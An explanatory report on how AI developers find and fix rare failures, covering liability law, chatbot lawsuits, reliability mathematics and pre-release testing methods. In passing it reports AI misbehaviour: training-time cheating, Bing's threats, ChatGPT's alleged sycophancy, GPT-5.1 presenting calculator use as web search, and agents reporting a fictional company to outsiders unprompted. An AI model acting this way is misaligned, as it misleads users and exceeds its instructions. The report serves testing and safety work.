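In all these examples, someone other than the developer can see or measure the fault. Companies sometimes try to prevent faults without that outside pressure, as Anthropic did when it discarded three days of training on an unreleased model. But a model that cheats in training is likely to be a worse product, so Anthropic also had a commercial reason to do this.

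### Liability after harm and safety rules before it

Where customers and investors can't provide enough pressure, the law might. It can make companies pay after they cause harm (liability), or tell them beforehand what precautions to take (regulation). Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in a law journal the following year, compares the two. He identifies four considerations:

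- Liability works better when the company knows more about the risk than a regulator does, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company. Regulation works better when the regulator knows more.
- Regulation is more useful when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for.
- Regulation is also more useful when victims are unlikely to sue, for example because they can't trace the harm to its source or because it is spread thinly over many people.
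- Liability can be cheaper to administer, since it costs money only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator usually has to check careful companies too.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the second and third considerations into mathematics. A company spends *x* on care, and *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as it spends more. If an accident would do harm *h*, society wants the company to choose the *x* that minimises

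x + p(x) × h.

The company minimises something different, because victims sue only with probability *q* and it cannot pay more than its assets, *y*:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y).

Suppose an AI company with $30 million in assets could cause $100 million of harm, and there is a 50% chance of a lawsuit if it does. The company will take as much care as if the harm were only $15 million.

Regulation avoids this weakness but has another. Shavell assumes that the regulator can't tell how much harm each company might do, so it must set one standard for all. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lenient for the most dangerous ones.

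For this reason he often favours using both regulation and liability. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would if there were no lawsuits, and the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires. If lawsuits are unlikely enough, or companies' assets small enough, liability adds nothing to regulation. Liability alone is best if victims always sue and companies can always pay.

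Shavell also considers companies that underestimate a risk the regulator understands, which strengthens the case for regulation. With a new kind of AI failure, the company and the regulator may well both fail to understand the risk. Fines and standards can then both be badly wrong, and somebody has to research the failure before anyone can set either sensibly.

#### Air Canada's damages

The Air Canada case met most of the conditions for liability to work. The airline could easily find out what its chatbot said, it could afford the damages, and Moffatt had a screenshot. Moffatt also paid only $125 in tribunal fees to sue over a loss of $650.88. Shavell notes that nobody sues if suing costs more than the loss, even when a very cheap precaution would have prevented the harm.

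Damages give a company less reason to prevent harm when few of the people it harms make a claim. If one in ten misled customers (an invented figure) made a claim like Moffatt's, the airline would expect to pay about $65 per misled customer, a tenth of the loss. Shavell proposes dividing the damages by the probability of having to pay, which would raise Moffatt's award from $650.88 to about $6,500.

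Moffatt also had to prove negligence, as claimants in most accident cases do. A court can reasonably ask whether an airline checked its chatbot against its own policy, but it would struggle to decide whether an AI developer had done enough research on why chatbots invent policies. Shavell gives research and development as an example of behaviour that is hard to include in a negligence standard. A company can escape liability by taking the usual precautions, so the negligence rule gives it a reason to do routine testing but much less reason to do anticipatory research.

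#### The state suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight US states (Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in their own courts, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a summary of a Platformer newsletter article. The states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and there are dozens of private suits.

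OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls. These measures came before the eight suits but after Florida's suit and many of the private ones, so litigation may already have influenced them.

A state can sue where individuals would not, which in Shavell's terms raises *q*. Individuals also have to show that ChatGPT caused their particular injury, which is very hard if the injured person was already ill or suicidal. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reported that the eight states rely on consumer protection laws. Such laws generally let a state penalise a company for misleading the public without proving what caused each injury.

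The penalties could be substantial, since states have won $942 million from Meta with a similar approach. The eight states also want courts to order safeguards for ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Such an order would protect future users much as a safety rule would, but only after others had allegedly been harmed. It would probably cover the kinds of harm in the complaints and leave OpenAI responsible for finding other kinds.

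The suits also concern people who don't use ChatGPT. A 2026 Fortune headline reads *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*. The victims of a hacking agent may have no contract with OpenAI and may not know which company's model attacked them, so private lawsuits are an unreliable deterrent in these cases.

#### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It is therefore unclear whether lawsuits over harm to young users caused the bankruptcy, but the case illustrates Shavell's point about companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause.

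Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company had marketed its service as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes their notice and reports that the service had more than 20 million monthly users. The company asked for permission to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets, and the court approved the auction rules on 4 November, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In early December, Character.AI announced a bid of just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval.

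That is about $1.60 for each monthly user, and other creditors have claims on it too, though insurance might add something. If a company expects to have so little left, a $100 million judgment will deter it little more than a $32 million one. Requiring precautions before release would avoid this problem, because the company would have to take them while it still has money.

The attorneys general wanted any sale to address child safety, age checks and privacy, which would put conditions on the next owner before it caused any harm. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) went further and called for the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had built its models. The assets for sale included users' private conversations, although one of the company's chatbots, posing as a therapist, had promised a tester that anything the tester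 shared would stay confidential.

#### Current legal duties

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have imposed duties both before release and after incidents, mostly on the largest developers. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, to reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them for violations since August 2026. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A separate California law, also in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots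 to have safeguards against encouraging suicide, and allows injured users to sue. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. None of these laws requires developers of general-purpose models to get a regulator's approval before release. The incidents that developers must report in California and New York are far more serious than a chatbot's wrong answer about a fare.

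## How reliable a system can become through repairs alone

A company has to find a fault before it can repair it. If it relies on customers to find faults, its progress depends on how often they run into each one. Common faults come up within days and rare ones may take years, so the pace of the first repairs is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

### Repairing single cases or whole groups

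Chang and colleagues use a mathematical model to support their call for fixing common causes. In the model, a system fails in *M* situations that its developer doesn't yet know about. In each round, one of these situations comes up at random, with equal probability. If the system still fails in it, the developer attempts a repair.

The situations also fall into *K* groups of equal size, each with its own common cause. The developer can respond to an error in either of two ways:

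- Repair only the situation that came up, which works with probability p_R.
- Try to repair the whole group, which works with a lower probability, p_P.

The average number of rounds until the system handles everything is

one situation at a time: (M / p_R) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

whole groups: (K / p_P) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K).

The first formula comes from adding up waiting times. When *s* faulty situations remain, the next round brings up one of them with probability *s*/*M*, and the repair then works with probability *p_R*. The developer therefore waits an average of *M* / (*s* × *p_R*) rounds for the next successful repair. The wait for the last situation is *M* times as long as the wait for the first. The second formula comes from the same calculation, with groups in place of situations.

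Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem. Someone who gets a random coupon in every packet of cereal soon has half the set, but then keeps getting duplicates while waiting for the last few.

Suppose there are 1,000 faulty situations in 50 groups, a narrow repair works 90% of the time, and a broad one works 45% of the time. Repairing whole groups takes about 500 rounds. Repairing one situation at a time takes about 8,300, most of them near the end:

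| Situations repaired one at a time | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| First 500 | 770 |
| Next 400 | 1,780 |
| Next 90 | 2,510 |
| Last 10 | 3,250 |

The last situation takes about 1,100 rounds, more than the first 500 combined. Better engineers would hardly reduce the total. Even if every narrow repair worked the first time, it would fall only to about 7,500 rounds, because the developer spends nearly all that time waiting for faults to appear.

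Broad repairs can therefore be worthwhile even if they usually fail. In this example, they need fewer rounds if they work more than about 2.7% of the time.

The strategies differ less in work than in number of rounds, because in most rounds the system meets a situation it can already handle and needs no repair. The developer makes about 1,100 repair attempts with the narrow strategy and 110 with the broad one, which is still a tenfold difference. Chang and colleagues point out that people do much of the work, such as reproducing the error, labelling data and reviewing the release.

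The strategies also leave different backlogs of errors that the developer has seen but not fixed. In the model, a developer whose repair fails moves on and tries again only when the same situation, or another in its group, comes up. In the example, the backlog under the narrow strategy peaks at about 39 situations after about 1,050 rounds. Under the broad strategy, it peaks at about 22 after 110 rounds and is nearly gone by round 1,000.

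#### What the comparison assumes

The broad strategy does this well partly because the model assumes the developer already knows the right groups. In practice, an error can belong to several groups. Chang and colleagues suggest that failing to stop for a firetruck at night might be a problem with public service vehicles, flashing lights or low visibility. They list six open research problems, including how to identify such factors and how to match errors to them. They have not built a system that does this, so the saving in the example is closer to the best possible result than to what a developer should expect.

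A bad grouping could make matters worse. If every situation in the example had its own separate cause, attempting broad repairs would take about 16,600 rounds, twice as many as making narrow ones. Chang and colleagues write that the backlog would be no worse even then, but by their formula it would be larger whenever broad repairs are less likely to succeed than narrow ones.

The firetruck and school bus example doesn't establish how often narrow repairs fail to generalise. The patch itself is a guess, and the two events may have involved different systems. Going by the headlines of the news reports that Chang and colleagues cite, the 2023 crash involved Tesla's Autopilot, whereas the 2025 event was a test of its Full Self-Driving software in which a car knocked down child-sized dummies. The second event was therefore apparently not an ordinary road accident. The laboratory experiments on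 filters and further training are better evidence on whether repairs generalise.

Chang and colleagues also accept that single repairs are sometimes good enough. An urgent failure may need a targeted fix immediately. A developer may be able to list all the possible errors, as an airline could if its chatbot used only prewritten answers. The errors may have no common causes, or a broad repair may be hundreds of times harder than a narrow one. The goal may also keep shifting, as it could for an AI system that makes memes. Users' reactions may then be the best available measure of success, although rare failures would still take a long time to appear.

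Even the broad strategy repairs each group only after its first error. In the example, the last group takes about 110 rounds to repair. If the first error in that group is a fatal crash, the repair comes too late to prevent it. Chang and colleagues propose drawing up the list of requirements from written documents, such as a driver's handbook, before collecting any data on failures. A developer could use such a list to test a system before release, but their theorems don't cover such testing.

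### A limit on the faults that remain

Real situations aren't equally likely. An older theory of software reliability allows each fault to have its own failure rate and still gives an upper limit on how often the remaining faults can cause failures. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, restate and extend this result, which they first published in 1996.

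Suppose a fault causes λ failures per conversation on average, where λ is a small number such as one in a million. The chance that it causes no failure in *t* conversations is about e^(−λt), where e ≈ 2.718. If the developer removes each fault the first time it causes a failure, this is also the chance that the fault is still there after *t* conversations. Its expected contribution to the failure rate is therefore

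λ × e^(−λt).

A frequent fault contributes little because the developer has almost certainly removed it. A very rare one contributes little because it hardly ever causes a failure. The worst faults are in between, as these figures for a chatbot that has had a million conversations show:

| Fault causes one failure per | Chance it is still there | Expected failures in the next million conversations |
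|---|---|---|
| 100,000 conversations | 0.005% | 0.0005 |
| 1 million conversations | 37% | 0.37 |
| 10 million conversations | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100 million conversations | 99% | 0.01 |

To find the exact maximum, differentiate with respect to λ. The derivative is (1 − λt) × e^(−λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t. Substituting this value gives a contribution of 1/(et). No fault can contribute more than this on average, whatever its rate, so *N* faults together contribute at most

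N / (et).

If the chatbot started with 100 faults, we should expect at most 37 failures per million conversations after it has had a million conversations, and at most 3.7 per million after ten million. Repairs can keep improving a system indefinitely, but lowering this limit tenfold requires ten times as much use.

The real failure rate is usually below this limit, which is reached only if every fault has the worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, derive a limit that is typically two or three times lower for complex software. They assume that the rates follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. A fault deep inside a program causes a failure only if the program takes a particular series of branches, so its rate is a product of many probabilities,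 and such products tend towards a log-normal distribution.

A similar argument might apply to AI. A neural network doesn't have branches of this kind, but the situations it encounters often combine several conditions, such as a firetruck at night in the rain. The overall pattern would stay the same, since this lower limit also falls in proportion to 1/t.

### Rare faults in IBM's software

Ed Adams's 1984 study of software failures at IBM shows how uneven the rates can be. Adams examined failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reproduce the data, which give these averages:

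| How often one user would meet the fault | Share of fixes | Share of failures that users meet |
|---|---|---|
| About once in 1,580 years or less | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| About once in 16 to 500 years | 37.0% | 43.3% |
| About once in 5 years or more | 1.4% | 53.7% |

A third of the fixes were for faults that a user would encounter about once in 5,000 years. The pattern was nearly the same in all nine products, even though the products were quite different.

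These figures favor repair after release, at least at first. A company that removes the 1.4% of faults that most often cause failures prevents more than half of the failures, and its customers will find those faults early. Cobb and Mills calculate that tests chosen to match real use are about 21 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures as tests meant to cover every path through the program. Customers provide the first kind of test just by using the program.

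The data also show that the number of repairs is a poor measure of progress, because a company could fix hundreds of the rarest faults without its customers noticing. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* describes a major system in which almost all the faults that testers found before release were in parts that rarely failed in use.

Counting failures treats them all as equally bad. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years and deletes a customer's database may matter more than one that misspells a name every week, but Adams's table does not include severity.

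### What failure-free operation proves

Even after repairing every known fault, a company may want to know how reliable its product has become. Some products must meet very strict requirements, such as the usual one for parts of civil aircraft, which is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines whether anyone could show that software meets such a standard.

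Suppose a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and nothing else is known about its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini represent this ignorance with a particular starting assumption about the failure rate, and update it on the failure-free run. The chance of surviving a further time *t* is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If *t* equals t₀, this is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

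Other starting assumptions give somewhat different numbers, but they can't close such a large gap. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who tests a program for only a thousand hours, and then believes it will probably last a million, must have been nearly as confident before the test. To justify that earlier confidence, a company would need other evidence, such as past success with its development methods. Littlewood and Strigini find this evidence helpful but weak. If a method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine successes, that is only about 91%.

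They also give an example of diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. By the 40th failure, testers had run the system for 6,380 units of time and could expect it to go about 289 units between failures. By the 130th failure, the testers had run it nearly 12 times as long, but the expected time between failures was less than four times as long. The remaining faults were rarer, so each took longer to find and removing it helped less.

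A repair can also greatly weaken the evidence from a long failure-free record, because the fix may have introduced a new and more serious fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to regain full confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time and watch for failures.

In the newsletter retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still stood by their basic message but noted that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt was now whether the simulation and the program that judges its results could be trusted. AI developers face the same doubt when they have one language model play the customer and another grade the answers. They can run a million conversations this way, but real customers may behave differently and the grader may overlook faults. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who claimed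 they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can prove, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

### Where AI systems break the assumptions

Bishop and Bloomfield's limit depends on four main assumptions: the developer removes a fault as soon as it causes a failure, removing it does not affect the other faults, the faults do not overlap, and the pattern of use stays the same. Calculating the limit also requires an estimate of *N*, the initial number of faults. The assumptions are only approximately true of ordinary software, and all of them are less true of AI systems.

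It is unclear what would count as one fault in a language model. A programmer can point to a faulty line of code, but a model's tendency to invent refund rules is spread over billions of learned numbers and may appear with any wording and any policy. Chang and colleagues made the number of faults, *M*, finite to favour one-at-a-time repair, but the list of faults has no end if new situations keep arising.

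Developers also often fail to notice a fault the first time it does harm. If each fault causes *d* failures before its removal, Bishop and Bloomfield's limit becomes Nd/(et). Suppose 20 customers receive an invented rule before one complains and the company fixes it. With *d* at 20, the limit for the chatbot with 100 faults and a million conversations rises from 37 failures per million to about 740. *d* could be far higher for flattery, because many users enjoy it.

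A repair can also be partial. Microsoft's measures made Bing's threats much rarer, but users could still provoke them a year later. Such a repair reduces the harm, but the next failure will take longer to appear, so the company may wrongly think it has fixed the fault.

Repairs that cause new faults are a bigger problem. Suppose each repair introduces *r* new faults on average, and the developer has to repair those too. Then *N* original faults require

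N × (1 + r + r² + …) = N / (1 − r)

repairs in total. With *r* = 0.2, the developer has a quarter more work. With *r* = 0.9 there is ten times as much, and if *r* is 1 or more the work never ends. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most of the failures in IBM's products to an attempt to fix an earlier failure. In this simple model, *r* is also the share of all faults that come from repairs, so IBM's *r* may well have been above one half.

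Nobody seems to have measured *r* for AI, and it probably differs greatly between kinds of repair. A filter doesn't change the model, whereas further training changes numbers the model uses for everything else and can make it lose something it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Chang and colleagues leave this out of their calculation and acknowledge that the omission makes their results optimistic.

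AI companies also replace their models often, as OpenAI did in moving ChatGPT from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 within about a year. Each new model may have new faults, and the old model's failure-free record is only indirect evidence about the new one. If *t* restarts from zero every few months, the limit N/(et) never gets very low. A company can keep some of its progress by turning old failures into release tests for the new model, but those tests cover only faults it has already found.

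Even if the model stays the same, people may start using it in unexpected ways, as they did with Bing's chat mode. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, followed a large operating system for two years after release and found that the kinds of events that exposed its faults changed over time. When use changes, a fault that rarely caused harm can start to cause it often. For example, a chatbot's habit of guessing matters more once customers let it book flights.

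Attackers make the rates nearly meaningless, because past use by honest customers gives little evidence about how a deliberate search for faults will go. A string of characters that defeats a model's safety training might come up by chance once in many billions of conversations, so it would rank among the least important faults under the theory. But an attacker looks for such strings and can use a successful one as often as they like. After each repair the attacker can search again, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did against 12 published defences.

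Because so many of the assumptions are false, reliability may stop improving even though repairs continue. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* finds that most data on testing and redesigning systems show a short period of frequent failures, then a long period with a low but constant failure rate. N/(et) keeps falling, so a constant rate would eventually exceed it, which means that at least one of the assumptions must be false in those cases.

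### Whether heavy use solves the problem

An AI company might reply, with good reason, that its products have so many users that rare faults soon appear. If 500 million people use a chatbot, a fault that each user would encounter, on average, once in 5,000 years affects about 270 of them every day. The 8,300 rounds in the earlier example might take a busy service a few minutes.

Telephone switches show that complex software can reach very high reliability in heavy use. Before a large outage in January 1990, the Bell system's switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, according to Littlewood and Strigini. Because so many switches were running, engineers could collect more evidence than a single switch would have given them in decades.

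However, heavy use reduces the risk to each user more than it reduces the total harm. Suppose a service has *u* conversations a day and has been running for *D* days, so that *t* = uD. The limit on failures per conversation is N/(euD). Multiplying by *u* gives the limit on failures per day:

N / (eD).

The limit does not depend on the number of users. With 100 initial faults, the limit after a year is about one failure every ten days, whether the service has a thousand conversations a day or a hundred million. Each customer of the larger service is far less likely to experience a failure, but the same number of people may be harmed before the repairs are complete, because the company finds each fault this way only after it has hurt somebody.

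This also assumes instant repairs, and delays lead to more failures on a busy service. If a fault causes one failure per million conversations, a company that handles a hundred million conversations a day and needs 30 days to retrain its model will have 3,000 more failures in that time. A service with a thousand conversations a day would probably have none.

Repairing failures after release works best when people notice and report them, each failure does little harm, and the company can fix it quickly without breaking something else. Misspellings, broken links and crashes mostly fit this description, but a mistaken refund rule fits it only if customers complain.

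Repair after release also works better for companies with many users doing similar things. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that test results from one setting don't predict its reliability in another. An airline that rents a popular model benefits from repairs prompted by other customers, but those customers' conversations won't reveal that the airline's own chatbot misstates its bereavement policy, a subject that may come up in only a few conversations a month.

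Developers can sometimes estimate how common a rare output is before it appears, by extrapolating from smaller tests. If they rely on heavy use instead, they learn about a fault only when it causes a failure. For a fault that could kill someone or release dangerous information, heavier use mainly makes the first failure happen sooner.

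## Methods for finding failures before release

A developer who wants to find a rare fault before users do has to find it with far fewer queries than users will send. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of queries, a test of *m* queries will produce it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m.

Suppose a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions once in ten million queries. A test of 10,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of revealing this, but if the chatbot answered a billion queries a day, it would give out such instructions about 100 times a day. The developer would need about 30 million test queries for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

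If 10,000 test queries produce no failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. On a service that handles a billion queries a day, that could still mean about 300,000 failures a day.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query might produce 999 refusals and one set of dangerous instructions. A tester who reads a single reply will probably see a refusal. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply shows the behaviour in question. Queries that pass an ordinary test can have very different elicitation probabilities, and the highest ones show how close the model is to failing.

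The forecast takes five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and collect test queries, say 1,000, of the kind that users will send.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query.
3. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out *S*, the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b. (The slope *a* is negative because high scores are rare.)
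5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, *n*. The highest score among them should be about ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability of e^(−e^(−ψₙ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line on this scale.

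In practice, the line means that the riskiest query gets worse in a regular way as the number of queries grows. If we write its elicitation probability as 1 in 10^z, then *z* shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. In this invented example, it shrinks by a third each time:

| Queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces the behaviour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
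| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | forecast |

The developer would probably not see any bad replies in the test. But someone planning for a million queries would learn that one of those queries is likely to produce a bad reply about once in 15 tries.

Many small risks can also add up when no single query is very risky. If each of *n* queries gets one reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is

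1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

A million queries with a one-in-a-million chance each would produce the behaviour with a probability of about 63%.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small samples, and compared them with results from the much larger remainder. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating any replies.

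In tests that used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful when the probabilities range over many factors of ten. Across all the sample sizes and models tested, the figure was 72%, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so a minority of the forecasts must have been very poor.

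Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they encourage a developer to release the model. This method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of just the top ten.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller but more realistic test. They generated at least 100 replies to each query and counted those that mentioned a key ingredient. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

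In another experiment, this time without attackers, the researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave a model various jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about matters such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. When no test prompt had made the bad answer the more likely one, the error rose to 14 points. A developer would most need a forecast in these cases, because nothing in the test would have warned of the problem.

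#### What the forecasts assume

The method assumes that test queries differ from real queries only in number. Adaptive attackers and new uses violate this assumption, as they do the assumptions behind Bishop and Bloomfield's limit. For example, Microsoft would have learned little about long Bing chats from testing a thousand short ones.

Someone also has to specify the behaviour first. An airline could use the method to forecast how often its chatbot will invent a refund rule, but not to discover a fault nobody has thought of.

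Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold. They argue that a forecast for billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. However, going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and a small error in the slope of the line causes a larger forecast error the further the line is extended.

Later work has supported or extended parts of the method. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded harmful requests to forecast the worst risk in the other 70%, and the forecasts came close. This is much easier than extrapolating a hundredfold. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise estimates of individual elicitation probabilities, which could improve the ten points that determine the line.

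*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a way to train agents so that their results on a few new tasks better predict their worst failures in a larger set. This could help a developer decide whether to release an agent, though an agent whose failures are easy to predict isn't necessarily safe.

### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

A company that already has users can make its test queries realistic by taking them from real conversations. OpenAI introduced an early form of this method, called production evaluations, in December 2025. Its successor is Deployment Simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It works as follows:

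1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and keeps each conversation up to that point. It removes identifying details and uses only conversations from people who allow this.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A language model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast for each kind.
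5. After release, OpenAI grades real replies in the same way and compares the results with the forecasts.

This method can find a fault that nobody has named, unlike that of Jones and colleagues. GPT-5.1 tended to use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, a behaviour called calculator hacking. When Williams and colleagues later simulated that model's release, the automated audit found this behaviour. It was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. The result is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the fault was fairly common.

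According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For example, if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might have been 15 in 100,000.

The comparison with other ways of forecasting is more mixed. OpenAI's usual tests rely on prompts that have caused trouble before. In 13 cases, a kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the usual tests in 7. A simpler forecast is that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast on only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and it was not more accurate overall. It did beat the forecast in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed a lot, and large changes are the most important ones for a release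 test to detect.

Williams and colleagues finalized their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real results. However, they made the forecasts with a version of the method updated after the model's release, so OpenAI could not have had these exact figures when it decided to launch.

#### What the simulation missed

The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which the audit had found in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

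To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own release with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have matched real use, but the results differed, so the main cause was a difference between the simulated and real systems rather than a change in what users asked. Without such differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI thinks the main problem was that the simulation used different software to generate the replies, and has since fixed this.

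Rare faults are harder to find. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a fault that occurs once in ten million conversations. OpenAI does not expect to measure faults rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages with the amounts of data it used. A fault at that threshold would occur 5,000 times a day on a service with a billion daily messages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism and calls for better estimates of rare, severe behaviour. In principle, a developer could apply the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues to replayed conversations.

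The simulation also covers only the kinds of use that its conversations come from. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. An airline that builds a chatbot on one of these models therefore can't assume that OpenAI has simulated its passengers' questions. The airline could replay past conversations itself, but only if it already has a chatbot.

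#### Agents and outside researchers

Replaying an AI agent's work is harder, because the agent may need to edit files or use websites that have changed since the original session. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could also harm outsiders, as Anthropic's hacking tests did.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. When the agent asked for a file or ran a command, this model wrote a plausible result. It could consult the original session, a copy of the program code from that time, a database of earlier tool results, and online services that it could read but not change. The researchers then showed a third model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulation was made without the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it was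 made with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This experiment used about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI's own employees, for which the company had the complete code. It would be harder to run on sessions from customers whose files OpenAI cannot see.

Outsiders without access to private conversations can replay public ones instead. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. That is surprisingly accurate for such old conversations. However, WildChat also came from users of OpenAI's models, so it may work less well for other companies' products.

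### Having other models search for faults

To test a model in situations that users have not yet created, a developer has to invent them. Doing this by hand requires building each scenario, running the model in it and reading the results. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a program that automates most of this work.

A researcher gives Petri a short instruction in plain language, such as "Pose as a bereaved airline customer and see whether the chatbot promises a refund that the policy forbids." One language model, the auditor, plans the scenario and plays the customer. It can also invent tools and their results, or return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Another model, the judge, scores the finished conversation for faults such as deception and sycophancy. Researchers then read the conversations with the most worrying scores.

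Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 instructions. Surprisingly, some AI agents that found evidence of wrongdoing in a fictional company's files tried to report it to outsiders without being asked, even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic then varied one part of the scenario at a time and found that the agents' behaviour depended heavily on how much independence their instructions gave them and on whether the company's leaders were involved. A company could use these findings to write safer instructions before giving an agent access to its email.

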